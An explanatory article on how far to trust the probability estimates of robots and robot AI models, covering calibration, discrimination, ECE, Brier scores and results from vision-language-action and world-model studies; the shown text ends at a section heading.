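# How far to trust a robot's probability estimates

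## What a robot's probability means and when it is calibrated

A robot acts on estimates because its cameras and laser scanners return noisy measurements, its map may be out of date, and its wheels slip. Its software therefore attaches probabilities to many of its results, such as what an object is, where the robot is, and whether a movement will succeed. A system's confidence is the probability it attaches to its own output or to the success of its task. A confidence of 95% is itself an estimate from software that can be wrong, and it may differ systematically from how often the robot is right.

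### The probabilities robots produce

The most familiar kind is a score on an object label. A neural network, a program that has learned from labelled examples, takes a camera image and returns a label such as "bicycle" with a number beside it. The Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used open-source collection of robot software, has standard formats for passing such results between programs. One format, *ObjectHypothesis*, has fields for the object's class and its score, which a comment in the file describes as a "probability or confidence value", by convention between 0 and 1. Another, *ObjectClassification*, is for self-driving software and pairs labels such as pedestrian, truck or animal with a probability in the same range.

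A robot's position estimate comes with a covariance, a matrix that describes the size and shape of its uncertainty. ROS's *PoseWithCovariance* stores this as 36 numbers, a six-by-six matrix covering three coordinates and three rotations. In the forum question *amcl_pose echo results explanation*, a user posted the output of AMCL, a program that locates a robot on a known map. The output placed the robot at x = −7.76 and y = −1.16 metres, with variances of 0.0027 and 0.0033. The square roots of those variances, about 5 and 6 centimetres, are the program's estimates of its typical errors in x and y. If the errors follow a bell curve, these figures imply a 95% probability that the true x lies within about 10 centimetres of the stated x.

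In a status report to the US Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX (2026) says its Starlink satellites manoeuvre when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10,000,000, compared with an industry standard of 1 in 10,000. Using SpaceX's threshold and some further criteria on miss distance, the satellites made 207,152 manoeuvres in six months. The system starts them autonomously, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) simulated a small wheeled robot driving down a corridor full of pedestrians. Its planner generates many candidate paths, computes a collision probability for each and discards those above a limit.

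A robot can also estimate the chance that the whole task succeeds. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) defines task-success confidence for such a model as the probability that the current attempt will eventually succeed, given the instruction and everything the robot has observed so far. This probability can change during the attempt. For an arm told to fold a towel, it might start at 50% and drop to 10% when the cloth slips.

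Finally, a language model can state its confidence in words, as in "I'm 90% sure this plan will work." *Blind Spots* (2026) asked language models for such a number before each computer-terminal task, gave them only the task instruction, and averaged five answers per task. Those were software tasks, but a robot that takes its plans from a language model can get a confidence estimate in the same way.

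### Calibration

Nothing in the way software computes any of these numbers guarantees that they match what happens. Calibration is the name for that match. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write C for the confidence a robot reports and Y for the outcome of the trial (one complete attempt at a task), with Y = 1 for success and Y = 0 for failure. A robot is perfectly calibrated if

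P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

The vertical bar means "given that". Among all the trials on which the robot reported a confidence of c, the share that succeeded should be c. For example, 80% of the trials with a reported confidence of 80% should succeed. The same condition works for any observable event. Serfling and colleagues apply it to collisions, where the predicted probability should match the observed frequency.

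The condition must hold separately at every value of c. A robot is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than its observed accuracy or, for a position estimate, when its stated error bounds are narrower than its actual errors. *Blind Spots* measures overconfidence as stated confidence minus actual success rate, averaged over all tasks. This is a reasonable summary, but errors can cancel. A model whose confidence is 20 points too high on half its tasks and 20 points too low on the other half would score zero.

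An overconfident planner, as Serfling and colleagues describe it, picks paths whose estimated collision risk is within the limit but whose actual risk exceeds it. An underconfident planner can leave the robot frozen in a crowd because no path looks safe enough.

### Two robots that succeed equally often

Calibration is easy to confuse with two other properties. Two imaginary robots each attempt a task 100 times, and each succeeds 80 times.

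| Robot | Stated confidence | Trials | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| B | 99% | 80 | 80 |
| B | 60% | 20 | 0 |

Their accuracy, the share of trials that come out right, is the same 80%. The base rate of success here is also 80%. A base rate is how often an event happens overall, regardless of the details of any one case.

Robot A is calibrated because it gave every attempt an 80% chance of success and 80% of the attempts succeeded. But its estimates don't help identify the 20 failures, since it gave them the same probability as the successes. Someone who wants to step in when the probability is low would have to step in every time or never.

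Robot B is miscalibrated. Its 99% is slightly too low, because all 80 of those trials succeeded, and its 60% is far too high, because it implies 12 successes in 20 trials and there were none. Its average stated confidence is 91.2%, but it succeeded in only 80% of trials, so it is overconfident by about 11 points overall. Robot B still has perfect discrimination, meaning that its estimates completely separate the trials that succeed from those that fail, even though the estimates themselves are off. A simple rule such as "call a person below 70%" therefore catches every failure.

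Robot A's number is the right one for estimating how many parts a shift will ruin, and Robot B's is the right one for deciding which attempt to interrupt. Robot B's fault is also easier to fix. With a record of outcomes, an engineer can map its 99% to nearly 100% and its 60% to nearly zero. Robot A gives the same number for every attempt, so remapping that number can't distinguish its failures from its successes.

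A robot can also be well calibrated even if it often fails. In Huang and colleagues' tests on a physical arm, towel-folding succeeded in 24 of 48 trials. A robot that reported a 50% chance of success before each trial would have been perfectly calibrated over those trials, despite being poor at folding towels.

Huang and colleagues included a predictor like Robot A as a reference. It gives every attempt the same confidence, the success rate in a set of earlier trials. Their own method checks how closely the state inside the VLA resembles its state during successful demonstrations. On a simulated benchmark, the constant predictor had a much lower expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency), at 0.017 compared with 0.062 for their method.

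They measured discrimination with a statistic called AUROC. The AUROC for failures is the probability that a randomly chosen failed trial had lower confidence than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5, as Robot A would, and perfect separation scores 1, as Robot B would. The constant predictor scored 0.500 and Huang and colleagues' method scored 0.876. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) uses the same statistic for AI agents that estimate whether a task can be completed at all.

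So a very low calibration error by itself may mean only that the robot reports the measured base rate every time. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside robotics. On some datasets, an AI model's confidence was distributed in much the same way for right and wrong answers.

### Why one failure refutes almost nothing

If a robot reports a 95% chance of success and then drops the glass, its estimate may still have been right, because a calibrated robot fails on one in twenty of the trials where it reports 95%. A single outcome can disprove a stated probability only if that probability is exactly 0% or 100%.

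The failure is still some evidence against the robot's estimate. An observer might suspect that the robot really succeeds half the time. A failure is ten times as likely if that suspicion is right (50%) as if the robot's estimate is right (5%). But each success is 1.9 times as likely if the robot's estimate is right, so four successes in a row outweigh the failure.

If a calibrated robot estimates a 95% chance of success in each of 100 trials, it should fail about five times. If the trials are independent, the probability that it fails 20 times or more is about one in ten million. After that many failures, it is much easier to believe that the 95% estimate is wrong.

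*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) includes two photographs that an image network mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other as "stone wall" with 88%. Confident failure is a real problem, but two examples can't establish that the network is overconfident, because even a calibrated network should be wrong about once in every six labels it gives at 83%.

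Checking calibration takes many trials. The error in an estimated frequency shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes for coin tosses, so halving the error takes four times as many trials. At a true success rate of 95%, the observed rate is typically off by about 5 percentage points after 20 trials and about 2 after 100. These trials must all have about the same stated confidence, because calibration is defined separately for each level. Zollo and Zemel used simulation partly because collecting enough trials on real robots would have cost too much. They ran 500 trials for each group of tasks and sorted them by confidence into 12 bins of roughly 42 trials. At a true success rate of 80%, the typical error with 42 trials is 6 points. Most people testing a real robot will have fewer than 500 trials and can expect less precise estimates.

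### Chance in the world and lack of knowledge

Even a well-calibrated probability doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would assign 50% to each answer in both cases. A dictionary would settle the meaning of the word but not the coin flip. Statisticians call uncertainty from chance aleatoric and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge epistemic.

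Usually there is some of each. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a coin you have just received. The flip is random, and you also don't know whether the coin is fair. After a thousand flips, you would know a lot about the coin, but the next flip would be just as random.

A single probability cannot show the mixture, because it is already an average over everything the robot's software does not know. For example, two robot arms about to fold a towel could both report a 50% chance of success. One has folded thousands of towels and succeeded with half of them. The other has never handled a towel, and its software treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If each arm then folds ten towels in a row without a failure, the experienced arm's estimate hardly changes, while the new arm's estimate rises, by the standard updating rule, to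 11 in 12, or about 92%.

A calibration test on first attempts would not have distinguished the new arm from the experienced one. If success rates across many new tasks really are spread evenly, half of all first attempts succeed, so the new arm's 50% is as well calibrated as the experienced arm's.

The difference matters when waiting, refusing or looking again is an option, and a robot often has one of these options. For example, ten supervised trials would be worth running on the new arm, but the owner would learn next to nothing from running them on the experienced one. The difference may not matter if someone has to act at once. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge the argument, common among Bayesian statisticians, that a forced decision needs only the probability.

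Whether uncertainty counts as chance or as a lack of knowledge depends on what one can measure. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that the uncertainty in a coin toss counts as chance until someone knows the coin's full physical state, when it becomes a lack of knowledge. For a robot with only a camera, whether a sealed carton is full or empty is effectively a matter of chance. With a scale under the carton, the robot can find out.

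The carton also doesn't fit the common textbook rule that lack of knowledge is whatever more data would remove. Ten thousand more photographs of sealed cartons would not change the odds, but weighing the carton once would settle the matter. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that there are cases where no amount of the kind of data the system meets in use reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation of another kind eliminates it. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reviews attempts to divide a model's total uncertainty into chance and ignorance, and concludes that no exact split is possible. In the work it reviews, estimates of chance were about as good at flagging unfamiliar inputs as estimates of ignorance, although the ignorance estimates were the ones meant to do this. Software that reports separate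 figures for the two therefore deserves some suspicion. It is more useful to ask which further observation would change the robot's probability, and often that observation has to come from a different sensor.

Anyone who relies on a robot's probability should first establish which event it refers to and compare it with outcomes (for a position estimate, with the actual errors). If they don't match, the next step is to check whether the cause is evidence counted twice, poor data, the network's training or changed conditions. The user can then correct the probability, make decisions with it and show it to the people who depend on it.

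## Establish which event the number refers to

In many VLAs, the software computes a confidence figure from the probabilities the network assigned to the robot's next small movement. A user who sees "confidence: 92%" beside a robot arm will normally read it as the chance that the arm finishes its job.

### How movement probabilities become one confidence value

Many VLAs were developed from language models and produce movements much as a language model produces text. A language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. In a token-based VLA, the tokens stand for movements. OpenVLA, an open-source model, uses seven per movement: three for shifting the hand, three for rotating it and one for the gripper. Each token stands for a narrow range of distances or angles.

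Zollo and Zemel turn these probabilities into one confidence value in three steps. For each of the seven dimensions, the network assigns a probability to every possible token. The robot executes the most probable token in each dimension. The software then averages the seven winning probabilities:

c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇) / 7.

Suppose the winning probabilities are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.99. The average is 0.83, so the robot reports 83%.

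It is hard to name an event that has this probability. If the seven choices were independent, the probability of the whole movement would be the product of their probabilities, 24%. The least likely choice has a probability of 60% and the most likely 99%. Zollo and Zemel compared several rules for combining such probabilities and found that the plain average gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) across all their models, at 0.137. But the minimum did better than the average for one model, MolmoAct (0.083 against 0.116), and the maximum did better for another, UniVLA (0.049 against 0.123), so the rule has to be chosen by trial and error.

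The network was trained to reproduce the movements in recorded demonstrations, so a 60% probability for a wrist rotation means roughly that demonstrators in similar situations turned the wrist that way 60% of the time. Training didn't take into account whether the task was completed, so the percentage isn't the chance of success. For example, an arm that can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right may give each direction 50% and succeed either way.

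The average may still be related to the chance of success, because a network tends to assign high probabilities in situations that resemble its training data, and a robot tends to succeed in those situations too. Zollo and Zemel therefore use the average as an estimate of that chance and test how accurate the estimate is.

### How well the value matched success

The experiments used four token-based VLAs in LIBERO, a simulator of household-style tasks for a robot arm. In the Spatial suite of tasks, the arm must pick up a bowl identified by its position. In Object it puts various groceries in a basket, in Goal it produces different results, such as an open drawer, and the 10 suite includes longer jobs, such as putting two items in a basket. Each suite has ten tasks with 50 starting positions each, for 500 trials. Including versions of OpenVLA with numbers rounded to save memory, there were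 22 combinations of model and suite. The confidence value was taken just before the arm first moved.

Each cell below gives the success rate and then the ECE for the 16 combinations without rounding.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 83%, 0.088 | 88%, 0.060 | 76%, 0.151 | 53%, 0.381 |
| MolmoAct | 86%, 0.113 | 94%, 0.046 | 85%, 0.129 | 77%, 0.175 |
| NORA | 89%, 0.099 | 96%, 0.210 | 88%, 0.065 | 67%, 0.184 |
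| UniVLA | 97%, 0.162 | 96%, 0.082 | 96%, 0.116 | 93%, 0.134 |

OpenVLA and MolmoAct become less well calibrated as tasks get harder. On the longest tasks, OpenVLA's calibration error is 38 percentage points. If all of that error is overconfidence, its average estimate was about 91%, and it succeeded 53% of the time.

NORA and UniVLA don't follow this pattern. NORA's largest error, 21 points, is on the suite where it succeeds most often. Only 4% of those trials failed, so overconfidence can account for at most 4 of the points. The rest must be underconfidence, which means NORA reports confidence well below its 96% success rate. A high success rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the confidence value is close to it.

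Zollo and Zemel suggest that the difference may come from what the tokens represent. In OpenVLA and MolmoAct, each token represents one dimension of the movement, and training directly adjusts its probability. UniVLA chooses four tokens from a set of 16 abstract codes, which a later stage translates into movement. NORA compresses a whole series of movements into its tokens. This explanation is plausible, but comparing these four models can't confirm it because they also differ in many other ways.

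They also replaced each trial's confidence with the model's average for that suite. This generally changed the Brier score (the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome) only a little. So differences in the model's confidence from one attempt to the next, measured before the first movement and used without adjustment, did little to improve its estimates.

### Why the value can rise after the task is lost

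A robot's probability estimates can become less reliable late in a task, even though the robot has seen more by then. In Zollo and Zemel's tests of OpenVLA, calibration error fell sharply over about the first half of the task, and the gap in confidence between successful and failed trials was usually widest around the middle. After that, calibration levelled off or got worse, in some cases almost returning to where it had started. UniVLA's estimates also improved at first and got worse later.

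The decline makes sense because the number measures the network's confidence in its next movement. Suppose the arm knocks over a bottle and can no longer reach it. The chance of putting that bottle on the rack is now close to zero, but the network still has to choose a next movement, and it may assign a high probability to withdrawing the hand or trying the grasp again. Its confidence can therefore rise even when the task is very likely to fail.

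Averaging the confidence over all steps so far separated successes from failures better, but it also moved the values close together. By the end, even trials in the lowest-confidence group had high stated confidence, although almost none of them had succeeded.

Zollo and Zemel sketch a rule under which a robot would stop mid-task if its confidence fell into the lowest tenth for that stage while its hand was near an object. In one attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, confidence dropped between 20% and 40% of the way through, before the arm knocked the bottle over, so the rule could have prevented the accident. In another, confidence began below the limit but recovered, and the robot succeeded. The rule would also have stopped at least one attempt that went on to succeed. These examples are hand-picked. A working robot would also need another way to estimate its progress, because "40% of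 the way through" is known only when the attempt is over.

### Rewording the instruction and correcting each dimension

"Pick up the coffee cup" and "grab the mug" ask for the same thing, but a VLA may give them different confidence values. To remove this effect, Zollo and Zemel had a language model write 20 rewordings of each instruction and averaged the VLA's confidence across them. The robot still moved according to the original wording. For OpenVLA, averaging reduced the ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on Spatial, from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal. For the other three models, tested on Spatial only, averaging made hardly any difference.

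The averaged value is even further from the probability of one particular movement. OpenVLA's first movement under a reworded instruction matched the original in all six motion dimensions only 10% to 43% of the time, depending on the suite. The differences were mostly small, but the average includes confidence in movements the robot never makes. It works better anyway, which is one more sign that the number is an indirect clue to success.

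The second remedy calibrates each of the seven dimensions separately. Their calibration errors differed by up to a factor of two, and no dimension was consistently the worst. Zollo and Zemel used Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve from stated confidence to recorded outcomes. They fitted one curve per dimension on a fifth of the trials and tested the curves on the rest, over 1,000 random splits. Separate curves consistently outperformed a single curve for the average, in some cases by almost 20%.

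This kind of correction also changes what the number refers to. The raw value comes from the probabilities of movements, but the curves used to correct it come from trials that ended in success or failure. This gives at least some basis for reading the corrected number as a chance of success on similar tasks.

These experiments all took place in simulation, with models fine-tuned on the same tasks. The simulator leaves out sensor noise, delays, worn parts and much else that makes real robots fail. Zollo and Zemel warn against taking their results as evidence that these models are safe to rely on in the real world.

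### Confidence without token probabilities

Many newer VLAs have no token probabilities to average. They use flow matching, which turns random noise step by step into a continuous movement and doesn't naturally provide a probability for the result. VLAConf, by Huang and colleagues, works with these models because it uses readings from the arm and the network's internal state, which is the set of numbers the network computes from the camera image and the instruction.

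Its first stage measures how familiar that state is. The method assigns 64 random coin flips, each recorded as +1 or −1, to every moment in a set of successful demonstrations, then trains a small additional network to predict the flips from the internal state. Since the flips are random, the best prediction for a state that occurs n times is the average of its n sets of flips. If a state occurs once, that average is the flips themselves, but if it occurs a hundred times, the flips nearly cancel and the average is close to 0. The expected square of the prediction is 1/n, or 1 and 0.01 in these two cases. A large output therefore means the state is rare among successful demonstrations.

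The small network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp and a bad sign after the lift.

The first stage measures only how rare a state is and uses no failed attempts. The second stage fits a Platt curve to trials with known outcomes, 50 per suite in the tests on π0.5, a flow-matching VLA. The curve gives rarer states a lower probability of success. This relies on Huang and colleagues' explicit assumption that a state with more support among successful demonstrations is more likely to lead to success. But a robot can still fail in a familiar scene, for example when a smooth glass slips out of the gripper.

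Halfway through the task on OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, Zollo and Zemel's rewording method had a lower ECE than VLAConf, 0.028 against 0.119, but VLAConf had the better Brier score, 0.107 against 0.165. Always stating the suite's success rate would have given a Brier score of about 0.167, so the rewording method reached its low ECE by staying near the base rate. It was also slower, taking 713 milliseconds per estimate against VLAConf's 65.

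Some of VLAConf's advantage at the halfway point may come from tracking elapsed time. For a successful attempt, "halfway" means half the time it took to succeed, which is known only afterwards. A failed attempt typically runs until the time limit, so its halfway point comes later. VLAConf takes the step number as an input, and in these tests it kept the highest rarity score so far, which can't fall as an attempt goes on. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these results are retrospective. The AUROC of 0.876 in the previous section comes from the same kind of test.

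Before the first movement, where this problem can't arise, VLAConf scored 0.161 on OpenVLA-OFT and 0.082 on π0.5. Always stating each suite's success rate would have scored about 0.163 and 0.079, so VLAConf added almost nothing to the base rate at that stage.

The results on a physical arm are no better. The last column below is the Brier score from always forecasting the task's overall success rate.

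| Task | Successes | VLAConf | Success rate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Duck into cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The comparison somewhat favours the simple forecast, which uses the success rate of the same trials it is scored on. Even so, these scores don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the signal "remains informative on physical rollouts".

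Their most encouraging result is from a simulated test in which a more capable policy briefly took over when confidence was low. Success rose from 88.7% without help to 94.7% when low confidence triggered help in a tenth of the trials, compared with 89.7% when the trials to help were chosen at random. With help in 30% of trials, the rate was only 92.0%. The selection again used complete recordings, so a robot could not have made it in real time.

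In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) run a small group of flow-matching models trained on the same data and score how much they disagree about the movement at each step of its generation. They report detecting failures with accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. The score measures lack of knowledge and, because it is a distance between models, has no fixed scale from 0 to 1. If all the models have learned the same mistake, they will agree and the score will be low.

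### World models that predict success for failing actions

Some robots get their estimates from a world model, a network that predicts what will happen if the robot makes a given series of movements. A planner can use the model to compare several options before the robot moves. This works only if the prediction depends on the movements.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested whether a world model predicts a worse result when the robot's movements lead to failure. They took successful demonstrations from LIBERO's Goal suite and altered the movements from some point on, for example by weakening the grip, tilting the wrist or releasing the object early. They then ran each altered sequence in the simulator, and 484 failed. Cosmos Policy, a publicly released world model that outputs a "value" for the expected result, gave 79% of these failures a value above 0.5.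 The value averaged 0.601 for the failing sequences and 0.603 for their successful counterparts, so it barely depended on how the arm moved.

A likely cause is the training data, which usually contains only one course of action for each situation. A network can fit such data perfectly by using the scene and ignoring the movements. Xu and colleagues prove this for a simplified case, but the proof doesn't show that Cosmos Policy works this way.

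The value reflects both whether the robot will succeed and how soon. It isn't a probability of success, and Xu and colleagues don't treat it as one. Its training target shrinks by 1% for every step that remains, so a certain success 69 steps away has a target of only 0.5. This may be why the model gave 99.7% of successful sequences in the longer LIBERO-10 tasks a value of 0.5 or less. A user who read these values as probabilities would wrongly expect nearly all of those sequences to fail.

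To repair the model, they continued its training with 242 verified failures and 580 altered sequences that had still succeeded. The share of failures with a value above 0.5 fell to 30%, or 38% on average over four training runs, and AUROC rose from 0.495 to 0.743. False alarms also increased, with the share of successful sequences valued at 0.5 or less rising from 31% to 38%. On LIBERO-10, the repaired model was still no better than guessing. In another run, they labelled all the altered sequences as failures, even those that had succeeded. This also reduced the overly high values, but largely by lowering the model's values for all sequences.

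They also tested a second world model, which predicts video, on a physical arm that picked up and placed a cup. With further training on successful demonstrations only, the model predicted a success-like ending for 27 of 30 failing sequences. After the repair, it did so for 10. A predicted image counted as success-like if it was closer to a recorded success than to a recorded failure. This measure seems to overcount successes. For the model before either treatment, it counted 13 predictions as successes on 15 of those sequences, while a majority of three human raters counted 8.

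The evidence is narrow because the physical tests cover one robot and two objects, and only 53 of the 484 simulated failures came from demonstrations outside the model's original training data. The released model was optimistic in 26% of those 53 cases, so the 79% figure may not hold in new situations. Better predictions also did not make the robot more successful.

### Vision-language models as judges

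A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can also label a recorded attempt as a success or failure. Developers use these labels to rank robots, select training data and trigger a retry. The attempt is already over, so the question is how often the labels are correct.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on recorded attempts, 2,197 in all, from 12 real and two simulated public sources. Each model answered yes or no without giving a probability. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 2025, scored 0.77. Newer models may do better.

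Five of the models were trained specifically to detect robot failures, and none of them did better than the general model it was built from. One of the five, RoboFAC-7B, has a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the attempts in that earlier test were failures. *FailBench* includes 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source, and RoboFAC-7B classified all 30 failures and 28 of the successes as failures.

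The models did best when the result was visible from which object had moved. They did worst on assembly work, where a part may stop just short of its seat, and no model scored above 0.60. When Navasardyan and colleagues cropped the video to the region that shows the result, Gemini's score rose by 2.3 points. They also read the written reasoning of another model, Gemma-4-31B-it, and found that it tended to judge doubtful cases to be successes. It once described an apple as visible inside a bowl after the robot had dropped the apple on the way. This was an informal reading of a small share of the errors, mostly from that one model. Two of the specialised detectors have a strong bias towards reporting failure.

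A supplier may have calibrated a robot's confidence using an imperfect judge's verdicts as the recorded outcomes, so the judge's errors can affect the robot's estimates even if the user never sees those verdicts. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of its attempts, and the judge correctly labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures. The judge will label about 72% of attempts as successes, and only 27% of the attempts it labels as failures will really have failed. A robot calibrated on those verdicts would report about 72% on average, because its number would be the probability that the judge labels an attempt a success.

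### What to ask the supplier

A supplier should be able to complete the sentence "This is the probability that … by …, given …". For a robot arm in a kitchen, the completed sentence might be "This is the probability that the bottle will be standing on the rack by the end of 60 seconds, given the instruction and the camera image taken before the first movement."

The first blank is for the event. If the supplier fills it with "the model chose the right action", the number probably comes from token probabilities, and the next question is whether anyone fitted it to the outcomes of whole tasks. If the event is success, the next question is whether a person, a sensor, a simulator or another model decided which attempts counted as successful. It also helps to ask whether the number refers to the current attempt or to the robot's general proficiency at this kind of task.

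The second blank is for the time span. The probability of success within one minute differs from the probability of eventual success with unlimited retries, and a value that shrinks with the number of remaining steps is neither of these probabilities.

The supplier should also say what information the estimate is based on. An estimate made from the first image can't account for a later slip. If the robot updates its estimate during the task, the supplier should show how the updates performed at moments the robot could itself identify, such as ten seconds after the start. Results for "halfway through" don't show this, because the robot can't identify the halfway point during the task.

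## Compare stated probabilities with outcomes

Once the supplier has named the event, the user can test the stated probabilities by running the robot many times, noting each one and counting how often the event happens. The user can do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet, but the result is easy to misread, mostly because robot trials are expensive and people run too few.

This section uses an invented example in which a robot arm picks metal parts off a tray. Before each of 200 grasps, it states the probability that it will lift the part and hold it for five seconds. It states only 0.95, 0.75 or 0.55, which keeps the arithmetic short.

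### Record the number before the outcome

Testers should define success in writing before the first trial. Otherwise someone has to decide afterwards whether a part that slipped and caught on a fingertip counts as held, when they already know what the robot predicted.

The software should log the probability at the moment the user would act on it. If the user is deciding whether to let the gripper close, the test should use the probability from just before it closes. A probability logged two seconds later may already reflect a slip.

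The record should include every trial with a stated probability. If an operator stops grasps that look doubtful and deletes those trials, the remaining ones will make the robot look better than it is, so the written rules should also cover interrupted attempts. If the robot refuses to grasp below some confidence level, the test can't check probabilities below that level because there are no outcomes to compare them with.

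The robot also has to stay the same while the record is collected. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, points out that changing the control rate or the number of past observations the software uses changes the system under test. So 100 grasps before such an update and 100 after it are two separate records rather than one record of 200.

### Group the trials and plot them

The next step is to group trials with the same or similar stated probabilities into bins and count the successes in each bin.

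| Stated | Trials | Successes | Observed | Stated minus observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 82 | 0.82 | +0.13 | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.45 to 0.74 |

A reliability diagram plots these results, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated robot lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Here the point for 0.95 lies well below the diagonal, so the robot is overconfident there, and the point for 0.55 lies slightly above it. From the lowest bin to the highest, the stated probability rises by 40 points but the success rate rises by only 22, so the robot exaggerates the difference between its good and bad grasps.

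The last column shows how far chance could have moved each observed frequency. It gives the Wilson interval, which for an observed frequency p̂ in n trials runs between

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval.

Over many tests, roughly 95% of such intervals contain the true success rate. A simpler textbook formula leaves out the z² terms, but *VoLo* (2026), which tests a system for long robot tasks, avoids that formula because it is unreliable for small samples with success rates near 0 or 1.

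Only the first interval excludes the stated probability. If the true success rate were 95%, the chance of 18 or more failures in 100 independent grasps would be about two in a million, so the record is strong evidence that the arm's 0.95 is too high. The results for 0.75 and 0.55 are compatible with perfect calibration, but also with errors of more than 15 points.

### Expected calibration error

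ECE condenses the diagram into one number. Each bin's gap counts in proportion to its share of the trials, whatever its direction:

ECE = (100/200) × 0.13 + (60/200) × 0.05 + (40/200) × 0.05 = 0.09.

The arm's probabilities are off by 9 percentage points on average. ECE is easy to interpret because it is in the same units as the probabilities. Some papers instead square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives more weight to large gaps. For this arm, the result is 0.098. Zollo and Zemel report both versions, so it is worth checking which one a supplier is quoting.

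Unlike ECE, the table shows whether the robot was overconfident or underconfident in each bin. Overconfidence in the top two bins adds 0.08 to the ECE, and underconfidence in the lowest bin adds 0.01.

ECE also doesn't measure discrimination. If the arm had stated 0.74 before every grasp, like Robot A in the first section, its ECE on this record would have been zero, since 148 of the 200 grasps succeeded. A report of a low ECE should therefore include a measure of discrimination, such as AUROC. This arm's AUROC is 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

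### The Brier score

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, reflects both calibration and discrimination. Lower scores are better. When the arm states a 0.95 probability of success, the squared difference is 0.0025 if the grasp succeeds and 0.9025 if it fails. The arm's Brier score over all 200 grasps is 0.1945.

That figure means little until it is split into three parts:

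Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

0.1945 = 0.0097 − 0.0076 + 0.1924.

Miscalibration is the weighted average of the squared gaps in the table: 0.5 × 0.13² + 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.05². Resolution measures how far the success rates of the bins lie from the overall rate of 0.74, which is 0.5 × 0.08² + 0.3 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.14². It lowers the score because a robot whose bins have very different success rates is separating easy grasps from hard ones. Base-rate uncertainty is 0.74 × 0.26, and it depends on the task alone. (The split is exact here because all trials in a bin have the same stated probability. With a range of values in each bin, small extra terms appear.)

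A constant forecast of 0.74 has no miscalibration and no resolution, so it scores 0.1924. The arm's own estimates score 0.1945, which is slightly worse. The arm can partly tell good grasps from bad ones, but its miscalibration raises the score slightly more than this ability lowers it. Replacing its estimates of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 with the observed success rates of 0.82, 0.70 and 0.60 would remove the miscalibration term and lower the score to 0.1848. The replacement values would probably score a little worse on new grasps, because they also fit the chance variation in this record.

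The difference between 0.1945 and 0.1924 is also much too small to rank the two forecasts. Its standard error, calculated from the differences on individual grasps, is about 0.010, five times the difference. The 200 grasps provide no evidence that the arm's raw numbers beat the plain success rate.

Brier scores from different tasks aren't comparable, because base-rate uncertainty depends on the task. A robot that always states the base rate scores 0.25 on a task where it succeeds half the time and 0.0475 on one where it succeeds 95% of the time. If a supplier quotes a Brier score of 0.05, the reader also needs the success rate to judge the robot's confidence.

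### Why honest numbers score best

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Suppose grasps of a certain kind succeed with probability p and the robot states c. Its expected Brier score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on what the robot states, and the first is zero only when c = p. With p = 0.82, the average penalty per grasp is 0.1476 if the robot states 0.82 and 0.1645 if it states 0.95.

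Scores without this property can reward exaggeration. Suppose an engineer used the distance between the probability and the outcome without squaring it. The expected score would be p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c, which for p = 0.82 equals 0.82 − 0.64c. This is lowest when c = 1, so the robot would do best by stating 100% every time, and a developer who tuned it on this score would make it overconfident.

### The log score

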